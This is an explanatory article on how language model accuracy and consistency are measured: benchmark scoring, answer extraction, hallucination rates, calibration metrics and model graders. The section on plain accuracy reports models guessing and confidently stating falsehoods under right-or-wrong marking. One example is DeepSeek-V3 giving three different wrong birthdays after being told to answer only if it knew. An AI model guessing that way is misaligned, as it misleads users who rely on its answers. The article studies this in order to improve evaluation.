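# How the accuracy and consistency of language model outputs are measured, and how far the measurements can be trusted

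## What goes into a score for a language model

A language model is a program that generates text piece by piece, each time predicting what is likely to come next. Researchers and companies usually compare these models on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the replies. They publish the result as one number, most often the percentage of correct answers. People use these scores to rank models, decide whether a model is fit for some job, and argue about whether the technology needs new rules.

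A language model's score is the result of a series of steps, and someone has to decide how to do each one. Readers can rarely tell from the published score what those decisions were.

### From a question to a percentage

A hypothetical benchmark has 200 multiple-choice questions, 150 on astronomy and 50 on geology. One of them is "Which gas makes up most of the atmosphere of Mars?", and the options are nitrogen (A), carbon dioxide (B), argon (C) and oxygen (D). The benchmark's file stores the question, the four options and the answer key, B, as a short record. An item is a question together with whatever the tester needs to mark it.

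Whoever wrote the file has already chosen the topics, the difficulty, the number of items and the multiple-choice format. Multiple choice avoids what Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, call the Key Problem. The problem is that the same idea can be worded in many ways, and the best automatic tools for recognising that two wordings mean the same thing are language models, which are what is being tested. If the reply has to be one of four letters, a few lines of ordinary code can mark it.

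Next, the harness, the software that feeds items to a model and marks the replies, puts each record into a prompt template. A template is a standard wording with gaps for the question and the options. Templates differ even for the same test. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes the templates that four public harnesses use for GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Two of the four ask for a last line consisting of "Answer:" and a letter. Two tell the model to think step by step. Some add a system message, a standing instruction before the question, which tells the model that it is a helpful assistant. A tester may also put a few solved examples before the question to show the model what a good reply looks like.

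The model now writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly the software picks among them. At temperature 1, the software uses these probabilities unchanged. At any other temperature T above zero, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one, so temperatures below 1 favour the most likely token even more. At zero, it always picks the most likely token. Suppose the model writes its answer letter immediately, and gives B a probability of 0.6 and A a probability of 0.4. At temperature 1, it will answer B in 60% of runs. At 0.5, the share rises to 69%, because squaring the probabilities gives 0.36 for B and 0.16 for A before rescaling. At zero, the share is in principle 100%. Among the four harnesses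 that Epoch AI compared, the default temperature was 0 in one, 0.5 in two and 1 in the other.

The tester has to fix other settings besides temperature. Many current models can reason for a longer or shorter time before answering, and the tester sets this "reasoning effort". Replies also have a length limit, and a limit that is too low cuts the model off before it reaches its answer. If the model's weights are public, several companies may host it, and they do not all run it the same way. For tasks such as repairing a program, the tester also needs a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and runs it as an agent that takes one action after another.

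Suppose the reply to the Mars question is a paragraph about planetary atmospheres that ends "Answer: B". The harness has to extract the letter, usually with a regular expression, which is a pattern that matches text of a certain form. A pattern for "Answer:" followed by a capital letter will find the B here, but it will miss an equally correct reply that ends "so it must be carbon dioxide". The tester can write a looser pattern or treat following the instructions as part of the test. Epoch AI does the latter on GPQA Diamond, giving no points to a reply in the wrong format. Biderman and colleagues point out that without the extraction code or the replies, an outsider can hardly separate a model's ability to follow the format from its knowledge of the subject.

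Some harnesses skip the written reply altogether. They show the model the question and compute how probable it finds each option as a continuation. The probability of an option is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, or in logarithms the sum:

log P(option | question) = log p(first token) + log p(second token, given the first) + …

The option with the highest total counts as the model's answer. Each extra token multiplies an option's probability by another number below one, so longer options tend to score lower, and a tester may choose to correct for length. For example, the correct answer might be "carbon dioxide", which is two tokens, with probability 0.30 for "carbon" and 0.90 for "dioxide" after it, while "nitrogen" is one token with probability 0.30. The products are 0.27 for carbon dioxide and 0.30 for nitrogen, so the model gets the item wrong. If the tester divides each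 option's summed logarithms by its number of tokens, carbon dioxide scores −0.65 and nitrogen −1.20, so the same model gets the item right. Many commercial services do not expose these probabilities, which is one reason testers often work from written replies.

Marking the Mars item means comparing the model's letter with the answer key and recording 1 or 0. Other kinds of item are more complicated to mark. A coding task comes with automatic tests that run the model's program. For free-text answers, testers often use a model grader, a second language model that judges the output of the model being tested.

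The last step is to combine the marks into a score, which can be done in several ways. Suppose the tester runs the Mars item four times and gets B, B, A, B, where B is correct. The mean mark is 0.75, while a majority vote gives 1. Pass@4, which counts an item as solved if any of four attempts succeeds, also gives 1. A rule that requires all four attempts to succeed gives 0. These rules measure different things about the model. *Best Practice*, a guide for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises choosing the rule that fits what the test is meant to measure and stating which rule was used.

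The tester then combines the results for all 200 items. If the model gets 135 of the 150 astronomy questions right and 25 of the 50 geology questions, it has 160 out of 200, or 80%. A tester who instead averages the two subject scores, 90% and 50%, will report 70%. For MMLU, a widely used test covering 57 subjects, Biderman and colleagues say the average over questions is the correct one, and that testers often don't report which average they used. The tester also needs a rule for requests that fail because a server is down. Epoch AI normally makes sure that no such errors remain before it reports a score, but when it compared the companies that serve models, it retried each failed request up to three times and counted the question as a failure if the retries failed too.

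Model developers, independent testers, government institutes and software companies all make these choices. Developers publish scores for their own products, and theirs are the only scores available for models they keep in-house. Biderman and colleagues describe such scores as advertisements as well as measurements, and complain that developers "grade their own homework". Independent testers run the models themselves where they can get access. Epoch AI, a research group funded mainly by grants and donations, runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and lets readers look through the individual replies. Government institutes both test models and write guidance. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has analysed the results of 22 leading models on three benchmarks, and is starting a programme to test volunteers' models on data it keeps unpublished.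 Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation issued a draft guide in January 2026. NIST's announcement of the guide, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". The International Network, which wrote the guide for outside testers, is made up of nine countries and the European Union. Software companies sell evaluation tools to businesses that want to score their own applications, such as a customer-service assistant. The vendor typically supplies the metric, and the customer supplies the questions.

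### Five words that are easy to confuse

Accuracy on a benchmark is the share of items marked correct. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) takes a broader definition from an international standard, which defines accuracy as the closeness of results to the true values or to values "accepted as being true". Benchmarks rely on accepted values, since a harness can only compare a reply with the answer key and cannot check it against the facts.

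Consistency is how often a model gives the same answer, or gets the same mark, when someone repeats or rewords a question. If the correct answer is "carbon dioxide", a model that answers "nitrogen" ten times out of ten is consistent but always wrong. One that gives each answer five times has an accuracy of 50% on that item and is about as inconsistent as a model can be with two answers. A model that switches between "nitrogen", "argon" and "oxygen" keeps changing its answer but gets a mark of zero every time, so anyone who reports consistency has to state whether they compared answers or marks.

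Reliability is wider. It means behaving dependably, and Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, break it down into consistency, robustness to small changes in conditions, predictability of failure, and safety, by which they mean a limit on how much damage a failure does. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) puts the predictability part as a plain question: when the system is confident, is it correct? Average accuracy cannot answer that. Imagine two models that both score 80% on the invented benchmark. One fails the same 40 questions on every run. The other has a one-in-five chance of failing any question on any run. People who use the model with fixed failures can learn what not to ask it, while people who use the erratic one have to check everything. (In educational testing "reliability" has a narrower sense, close to the consistency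 of scores when the same person sits the test again. Readers who come from that field should expect some confusion.)

Validity is the degree to which a score supports a claim based on it, so it depends on the claim as well as the test. An 80% on the invented benchmark is decent evidence that the model can pick the right option in questions like these, but much weaker evidence that it could help a geologist in the field. The claim is often about a construct, an ability such as reasoning that nobody can observe directly. Construct validity is how well the test matches that ability.

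Reproducibility is whether another tester who follows the same description gets the same score. The Association for Computing Machinery's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) calls a result "reproduced" when a different team obtains it with the original team's materials, and "replicated" when the different team has built its own materials independently. The association swapped the two terms that year, so older computing papers may use them the other way round. Discussions of language models mostly use "reproducibility" for both.

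The nitrogen model's score of zero on the Mars item is easy to reproduce. If the benchmark's author had mistakenly entered A (nitrogen) in the answer key, the same model would score 100% on the item, and that score would be just as easy to reproduce. Its measured accuracy would be perfect, but the score would be no evidence that the model knows about Mars.

### True, or true to the source

In many commercial uses, a model's answer is compared with a set of documents rather than an answer key, because the system uses a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. When a user asks a question, software searches a collection, such as a company's manuals, and places the passages it finds in the prompt. The model then answers from those passages. The operator can update the collection without retraining the model, and can trace an answer back to a page.

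An answer is faithful if the supplied text supports every claim in it. Suppose a shop has cut its return period from 30 days to 14, but its assistant retrieves an old page that still lists 30. If the assistant answers "30 days", the answer is faithful but false. The correct answer, "14 days", would be unfaithful because the supplied text doesn't support it.

The word "hallucination" covers both kinds of failure, so two surveys, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) and *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), separate factuality hallucinations, which conflict with real-world facts, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the prompt or the source. The *comprehensive taxonomy* illustrates unfaithfulness with an article that says the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019 and a summary that says the regulator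 rejected it. That summary is also factually wrong. The two standards are easy to confuse because many real errors violate both.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, state the difference exactly for questions that come with a short reference answer. Under their faithfulness rule, an answer counts as hallucinated if it contains any claim that the reference does not support. Under their factual-correctness rule, it counts as hallucinated only if a claim contradicts the reference or if some specific claim, such as a date or a name, is untrue. With "carbon dioxide" as the reference for the Mars question, the rules mostly agree:

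- "Carbon dioxide" passes both.
- "Nitrogen" fails both.
- "Carbon dioxide, at about 40%" fails both, because the added figure is wrong.
- "Carbon dioxide, at about 95%" passes on factual correctness and fails on faithfulness, because the added figure is right but the reference does not contain it.

The factual-correctness rule still depends on the reference being correct. If the shop's old page were the reference, the true answer of 14 days would be marked wrong because it contradicts the page. Valjakka and colleagues do not object to faithfulness itself, which they note is often the intended target in retrieval-augmented generation and summarising, where the reader wants to know what the source says.

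### Scoring a detector

Some evaluation tools act as detectors, flagging answers that look unfaithful rather than producing a percentage of right answers. To find out how good a detector is, testers have people label a set of answers and compare those labels with the detector's flags. Suppose people labelled 1,000 answers from the shop's assistant and found an unsupported claim in 100 of them.

| | People found an unsupported claim | People found none |
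|---|---|---|
| Detector flagged the answer | 80 | 90 |
| Detector passed the answer | 20 | 810 |

The base rate is the share of all answers that have the fault (here 100 of 1,000, or 10%). Sensitivity, also known as recall, is the share of faulty answers that the detector catches (80 of 100, or 80%). Specificity is the share of clean answers that it passes (810 of 900, or 90%). Precision is the share of flagged answers that are faulty (80 of 170, or 47%). Instead of sensitivity and specificity, some authors report the false-negative rate, which is one minus sensitivity (20% here), and the false-positive rate, which is one minus specificity (10%).

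Accuracy alone is a poor measure of a detector. This one agrees with the human labels on 890 of 1,000 answers (89%), but a program that never flagged anything would agree on 900 (90%).

Precision needs care for another reason, which is that it moves with the base rate:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The precision of the same detector, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, rises to 89% on a test set in which half the answers are faulty. On traffic from an assistant that errs once in a hundred answers, it drops to about 7%, so about thirteen of every fourteen flags are false alarms. A buyer who knows only the detector's precision on the seller's test set therefore cannot tell what precision to expect on their own system. They can estimate it from the sensitivity, the specificity and a rough idea of how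 often their system errs, provided its errors are about as easy to detect as those in the test.

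## Marking answers right, wrong or declined

A short program that compares replies with the answer key costs almost nothing to run and always gives the same reply the same mark, but each method of comparison produces a different kind of error.

### Comparing a reply with the key

Exact match scores a reply 1 if it is identical to the key and 0 otherwise. Testers usually convert both to lower case and strip the punctuation first, so that "Carbon dioxide." matches "carbon dioxide". Exact match rarely passes a wrong answer, but it fails right answers that are worded differently. If the question about the atmosphere of Mars were asked without answer options, "CO2" would score 0.

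Some testers give partial credit for the words that a reply shares with the key. In this setting, precision is the share of the reply's words that appear in the key, and recall is the share of the key's words that appear in the reply. The mark, known as F1, combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For example, "mostly carbon dioxide" has a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.8.

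| Reply (key: "carbon dioxide") | Exact match | F1 | A person's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide. | 1 | 1 | right |
| mostly carbon dioxide | 0 | 0.8 | right |
| CO2 | 0 | 0 | right |
| not carbon dioxide | 0 | 0.8 | wrong |
| carbon monoxide | 0 | 0.5 | wrong |

Word overlap scores an answer by the words it shares with the reference answer, without regard to their meaning. If the reference answer is "carbon dioxide", then "not carbon dioxide" scores as high as "mostly carbon dioxide", and "carbon monoxide", a different gas, gets half marks.

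Multiple choice avoids the wording problem, but if the model writes out its reply, the harness still has to extract the letter. Suppose the extraction rule searches for "Answer:", then a space, then a capital letter from A to D. If a model correctly chooses B but puts "Answer:" in bold, the harness receives `**Answer:** B`. The asterisks between the colon and the space prevent a match, so the harness records a zero. A model that gets 80% of the items right but formats a quarter of its replies this way will score about 60%.

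Looser rules cause other errors. A rule that accepts any standalone capital letter from A to D will count "A planet like Mars has little nitrogen" as answer A. A rule that takes the first "Answer:" in a reply will mark a model wrong if it writes "Answer: A" and then corrects it to B. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and publishes the results, uses pattern matching to extract the answer letter in two of its multiple-choice tests. For the open questions in HLE-Diamond, a difficult general exam, it uses a language model to judge whether the reply is equivalent to the answer key.

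Comparing the probabilities of the options avoids the need to extract an answer. However, one option always has the highest probability, so the harness can't record that a model would have declined to answer. The model also can't work through a calculation first.

If the answer is a number, the harness can convert both the reply and the key to numbers, so that 0.5, 1/2 and 50% count as equal, and then accept any reply within a set tolerance of the key. The right tolerance depends on the question. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) ask for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the key is 24.8. A harness with a 1% tolerance would accept 25, but their marking scheme counts it as only partly correct.

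Formulas are harder to mark because the same answer can be written in different ways, such as x² − 1 and (x − 1)(x + 1). An algebra program can subtract one expression from the other and check whether the difference simplifies to zero. No program can settle every case this way, so some harnesses substitute a few values of x and compare the results. This can pass a wrong answer. For example, a harness that tries only positive numbers will treat x and the absolute value of x as equal, because they differ only when x is negative.

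For code, the answer key is usually a set of unit tests. Each test runs the model's program on a given input and compares the result with the expected one. SWE-bench, in which models repair real software, marks a repair as successful if it passes such tests. Tests can accept a correct program however it is written, but they check only the cases that somebody thought to include. A function that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year will pass tests for 2023, 2024 and 2028 but give the wrong answer for 2100. Tests can also fail a correct program, for instance by requiring an exact error message that wasn't in the instructions.

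Code that passes its tests can still be hard to maintain. FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark, therefore combines tests with a list of criteria that a model grader applies, and gives zero to any change that fails an essential check. AutomationBench-AA, a test of office tasks such as updating customer records, uses programs to check the final state of the simulated software. It gives partial credit for the objectives a model completes, but no credit if the model has broken something it was supposed to leave alone.

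### Why plain accuracy rewards guessing

Most of these rules give "I don't know" a zero, the same as a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is one reason models keep stating falsehoods with confidence (hallucination in the factual sense). Three of the four authors work at OpenAI.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing. If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns p marks on average and declining earns 0, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. In one example, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, was asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Guessing is still the best policy under this marking, since even a random date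 has about a one in 365 chance of being right.

The reward for guessing is much larger on multiple-choice tests. For example, two models with the same knowledge might both be able to answer 600 of 1,000 four-option questions. If the first declines the remaining 400, it scores 60%. If the second guesses at random on them, it gets about 100 right and scores about 70%, but it also gives about 300 wrong answers. With ten options per question, it would still score about 64%.

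Kalai and colleagues checked how ten widely used benchmarks treat declined answers. Nine of them, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, mark replies right or wrong and give no credit for declining. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model scores replies from 1 to 10. Kalai and colleagues think "I don't know" may score lower under its criteria than a passable answer that contains false claims. Some newer tests allow for declining. For example, Artificial Analysis now runs a multiple-choice version of Humanity's Last Exam with an option to decline.

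The authors conclude that tuning models to do well on such benchmarks makes them guess. The arithmetic about expected marks is beyond dispute, but this conclusion is an argument about incentives, which they did not test by training models under different marking schemes and comparing them. Benchmarks may not be the only pressure to guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to the human ratings that developers use in training, because raters often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one.

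### A penalty for wrong answers

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to take marks off for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a declined one earns 0 and a wrong one loses k. A model whose best guess has probability p of being right can then expect

p × 1 − (1 − p) × k

marks for answering. This is above zero when k is less than p/(1 − p). To make answering worthwhile only when p is above some threshold t, the tester sets the expected mark to zero at p = t and solves for k:

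k = t/(1 − t)

The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 at a threshold of 50% and 9 at a threshold of 90%. For 75%, the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3. A threshold of zero carries no penalty, which is ordinary right-or-wrong marking. On four-option questions, a threshold of 25% gives a penalty of 1/3, which exactly cancels the average gain from picking at random. The guesser with 700 right and 300 wrong then drops to 600 marks, the same as the model that declined.

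Exams for people have long used penalties for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues cite India's entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT, which state the penalty in their instructions. They want benchmarks to do the same, by putting the confidence threshold and the penalty in the prompt. A model can then do best at every threshold by answering only when its confidence is above it. If the prompt leaves the threshold out, a model tuned for caution will do well under a heavy penalty and badly under a light one, and the ranking of models will depend partly on a threshold that none of them was given.

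Stating the threshold also makes the policy testable. A tester can run the same questions with thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, then check whether the model declines more often as the threshold t rises and whether at least a share t of the answers it gives are right. The paper proposes adding thresholds to well-known benchmarks rather than creating more separate tests for hallucination, because developers will probably keep trying to improve the scores that get the most attention.

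### The hallucination rate in AA-Omniscience

Jackson and colleagues, all at Artificial Analysis, built one of those special tests, AA-Omniscience, to measure what models know without tools or documents, and whether they decline when they don't know. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models are prompted to give just the answer, and told that admitting ignorance is better than getting the answer wrong.

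A grader model then sorts the replies into four groups. For the question about coal coke, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply saying the model isn't certain without checking a source counts as not attempted. The grader's instructions require a number to be right to the last significant figure of the key, but one of their examples accepts 1.75 when the key is 1.73 metres.

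Jackson and colleagues define the hallucination rate as

wrong ÷ (wrong + partly correct + declined)

The denominator of the hallucination rate is the number of questions that the model did not get fully right. "Hallucination" here means a factual error, as judged by the key, not unfaithfulness to a source. A second measure, an index now called the net score, is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the number of questions and multiplied by 100. This amounts to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, or a confidence threshold of 50% for answering, although the prompt doesn't state this.

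A hallucination rate of 60% does not necessarily mean that 60% of a model's answers are false. The table shows results for three invented models on 1,000 questions, with no partly correct answers.

| | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 600 | 400 | 900 |
| Wrong | 240 | 60 | 80 |
| Declined | 160 | 540 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 40% | 90% |
| Hallucination rate | 240/400 = 60% | 60/600 = 10% | 80/100 = 80% |
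| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 29% | 13% | 8% |
| Total marks, penalty of 1 | 360 | 340 | 820 |
| Total marks, penalty of 3 | −120 | 220 | 660 |
| Total marks, penalty of 9 | −1,560 | −140 | 180 |

Model Z has the highest hallucination rate, yet it gives only a third as many wrong answers as Model X. Someone who asks questions like those in the test will meet fewer falsehoods from Z, and a smaller share of its answers will be false than with either of the others. What the 80% does show is that when Z fails to get a question right, it nearly always gives a wrong answer instead of declining. That matters more to someone who plans to ask harder questions. If each model could get only 300 of 1,000 right and its hallucination rate stayed the same, Z would give 560 wrong answers, X 420 and Y 70. (The rates might well change on harder questions, so this is only a rough guide.)

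X scores slightly higher than Y when the penalty for a wrong answer is one mark, but much lower when it is three.

The hallucination rate can also get worse when a model learns more. If Z learned the answers to the 20 questions it declined, it would have 920 right and 80 wrong, and its hallucination rate would rise from 80% to 100%. This can affect a model's overall ranking. In its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests, Artificial Analysis gives AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10%, and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. The improved Z would gain 0.2 points for accuracy and lose 1 point for hallucination.

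Conversely, a model that gets few answers right can still have a low rate if it declines often. The lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed for the older version of the test was 1%, for the very small model MiniCPM5-1B. The net score has a similar weakness, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have ranked it fourth among the 36 models they tested in 2025, because only three scored above zero. They suggest a later version might cut the penalty to 0.5, which would lower the threshold for answering to a one-in-three chance of being right.

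### Recent rates

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the question set with version 1.1. It removed the public questions and those that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected faulty ones. The new version has 3,000 questions, and each model answers them once. Rates from 2025, such as 81% for GPT-5 at high effort and 64% for Grok 4, are therefore not directly comparable with the current ones. In the table, the October figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), the November figures from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the undated figures from its running results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

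| Model | Reasoning effort | Date | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | high | 28 October 2026 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | medium | undated | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | high | 28 October 2026 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | max | 28 October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | max | 28 October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | max | 17 November 2026 | 55% |
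| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | max | undated | about 57% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | max | 17 November 2026 | 59% |

The figure for Claude Fable 5.2 is calculated from two others. The model got 79% of the questions right and had a net score of 67, so it got about 12% wrong, which is 57% of the 21% it didn't get right. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%. The two rows for Gemini 4 Carbon show why the effort setting should be listed next to the rate.

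Claude Fable 5.2 looks much like Model Z, with a high hallucination rate and the highest accuracy on the list. Gemini 4 Argon got 48% right and had a net score of 46, so it got about 2% wrong. Its hallucination rate is about a fourteenth of Fable's, but its share of wrong answers is about a sixth of Fable's, and it answers far fewer questions correctly. With a penalty of k marks for each wrong answer, Fable scores 79 − 12k per hundred questions and Argon scores 48 − 2k, and the two are equal when k is about 3. At least for questions like these, Argon is the better choice if a false answer does more than about three times as much harm as a right answer does good, and Fable is better if it does less.

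### Marking stated confidence

If a test uses a single penalty for wrong answers, the tester has to decide how bad a wrong answer is. Alternatively, the tester can ask the model for the probability that each answer is right and let users set their own threshold for accepting answers. The tester then has to mark those probabilities too. In the formulas below, pᵢ is the model's confidence in its answer to item i, yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and n is the number of items.

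Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* describes the usual fault as overestimation, in which answers given with 90% confidence are right much less than 90% of the time. To measure calibration error, the tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the items:

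calibration error = Σ (items in bin ÷ n) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Discrimination is how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It equals the chance that a right answer picked at random has a higher confidence than a wrong answer picked at random:

AUROC = (right–wrong pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence + half the ties) ÷ all right–wrong pairs

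A perfect separation gives 1, and confidence that carries no information gives 0.5.

The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and result, so lower is better:

Brier score = (1 ÷ n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Suppose three models answer the same five items and all get items 1, 2 and 4 right, but state different confidences.

| | Result | Varied confidence | Flat confidence | High confidence |
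|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | right | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| Item 2 | right | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| Item 3 | wrong | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.98 |
| Item 4 | right | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| Item 5 | wrong | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.98 |
| Calibration error (two bins) | | 0.10 | 0 | 0.39 |
| AUROC | | 0.83 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Brier score | | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.38 |

The varied model's answers go into two bins, one for confidences up to 0.5 and one for those above. The upper bin holds four items with an average confidence of 0.8 and an accuracy of 0.75. The lower bin holds one wrong answer with a confidence of 0.3. The calibration error is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.10. There are six ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has the higher confidence in every pair except item 4 with item 3, so the AUROC is 5/6. The squared distances are 0.01, 0.01, 0.64, 0.16 and 0.09, and their average is 0.18.

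The flat model is perfectly calibrated, since its confidence is always 60% and 60% of its answers are right, but that confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. The high-confidence model is poorly calibrated, but a cut-off of 0.985 would perfectly separate its right answers from its wrong ones. A user would need a set of marked answers to find that cut-off, because a confidence of 0.98, taken at face value, means an answer is almost certainly right.

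Calibration error also depends on how the tester bins the answers. If the tester sorts the varied model's answers into ten bins of equal width instead of two, its calibration error rises from 0.10 to 0.34, though its answers and confidences are the same. The effect is extreme here because there are only five items, but two published calibration errors are comparable only if the testers binned the answers in the same way.

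The Brier score needs no bins, and it rewards honesty in the way the penalty for wrong answers was meant to. If the true chance that an answer is right is q and the model states p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right is zero when p equals q, so overstating or understating confidence cannot improve the expected score. The second term depends only on how uncertain the answer is. A perfectly calibrated model therefore has an expected Brier score of 0.09 if it states 90% confidence on every item of an easy benchmark, and 0.24 if it states 60% on every item of a harder one.

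## Using one language model to grade another

No answer key can list every good reply to "Why can't liquid water last on the surface of Mars?", and a program that counts the words a reply shares with a reference answer can't distinguish a sound explanation from a confused one. People can grade such replies, but slowly. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), annotators paid about $25 an hour took an average of 12 minutes to compare each pair of model answers on five criteria. For the benchmark's 2,205 pairs, that comes to about 440 hours and $11,000.

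A language model can grade another model's answers much faster than people can, and for much less money. This method, often called LLM-as-a-judge, became common after 2023. That year, researchers published MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, and used it to compare models' verdicts with people's.

Some testers use a grader only where simpler methods fail. In *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026), a program first compares each reply to a search question with a list of accepted answers. Replies that match count as correct. The rest go to the grader, which can recognize correct answers that are worded differently, so the grader can only raise the score.

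### Four forms of grading

In the simplest form, the grader compares an answer with a reference answer. It receives the question, the reference and the answer to mark, and returns a verdict. An invented prompt might read:

> You are marking a science test. Mark the answer CORRECT if it means the same as the reference answer, even if the wording differs. Mark it INCORRECT if it contradicts the reference or leaves out an essential part. Give one sentence of reasoning, then the verdict on its own line.
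>
> Question: Why can't liquid water last on the surface of Mars?
>
> Reference answer: The air pressure is too low, so water soon boils away or freezes.
>
> Answer to mark: With such a thin atmosphere, any puddle would quickly turn to vapour or ice.

The grader might return "The answer gives the same cause and both outcomes", followed by "CORRECT" on the next line. The harness extracts the last word and records a 1.

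Any fault in the reference answer carries over to the marks. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues had five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, mark answers to 1,151 school and university physics questions. The models did this with no solution, with the official solution and with a deliberately false one. The official solutions brought the marks closer to those of human markers and the false ones moved them further away, which suggests that the graders followed the solution instead of checking the physics. A reference can also be correct but incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that graders given only a reference give low scores to correct answers that the reference omits.

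The second form replaces the reference with a rubric, a list of criteria with marks for each. A rubric for the Mars question might give one mark for low pressure, one for evaporation and one for freezing. Other rubrics are more general. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had graders score medical answers from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness. The Mars criteria leave the grader little to decide, but a score for "clinical utility" depends heavily on the grader's own standards.

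In the third form, the grader reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. This avoids having to define what a 4 out of 5 means, but it doesn't show whether either answer is good. It can also produce a winner when the answers hardly differ. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, chose 29 pairs of similarly good answers and had two small OpenAI models compare the answers in each pair and also score each answer separately, 50 times over. The average scores within a pair differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 for one grader and 0.36 for the other, yet the graders usually picked a winner.

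Finally, a tester can give the grader only the question and one answer, and ask whether the answer is correct. This is the only option when nobody knows the right answer in advance, and the grade depends entirely on what the grader learned in training.

### Checking a grader against people

To find out how good a grader is, testers have people mark a sample of the same answers. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal question answering, gives the results of such a check as percentages of all the answers in the sample:

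| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Grader: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Grader: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

Raw agreement is the share of answers on which the two verdicts match, here 61.2 + 27.1 = 88.3%. Some of that would happen by chance. The grader accepted 62.1% of the answers and the people accepted 72.0%. If the verdicts had nothing to do with each other, both would accept 0.621 × 0.720 = 44.7% of the answers and both would reject 0.379 × 0.280 = 10.6%, for a chance agreement of 55.3%. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the grader achieves:

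κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The grader's kappa is (0.883 − 0.553) ÷ (1 − 0.553) = 0.74, where 0.883 is its observed agreement with people and 0.553 is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. A grader that accepted every answer would agree with the people 72% of the time, but its kappa would be 0. Two of the study's authors, marking independently, reached a kappa of 0.88 with each other, so the grader agreed with people less than they agreed among themselves.

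Unlike those two numbers, sensitivity and specificity show whether a grader is too strict or too lenient. When correct answers count as positives, sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts (61.2 ÷ 72.0 = 85%), and specificity is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects (27.1 ÷ 28.0 = 97%). This grader was too strict, often rejecting answers that were right but not specific enough. It put the model's accuracy at 62%, while people put it at 72%.

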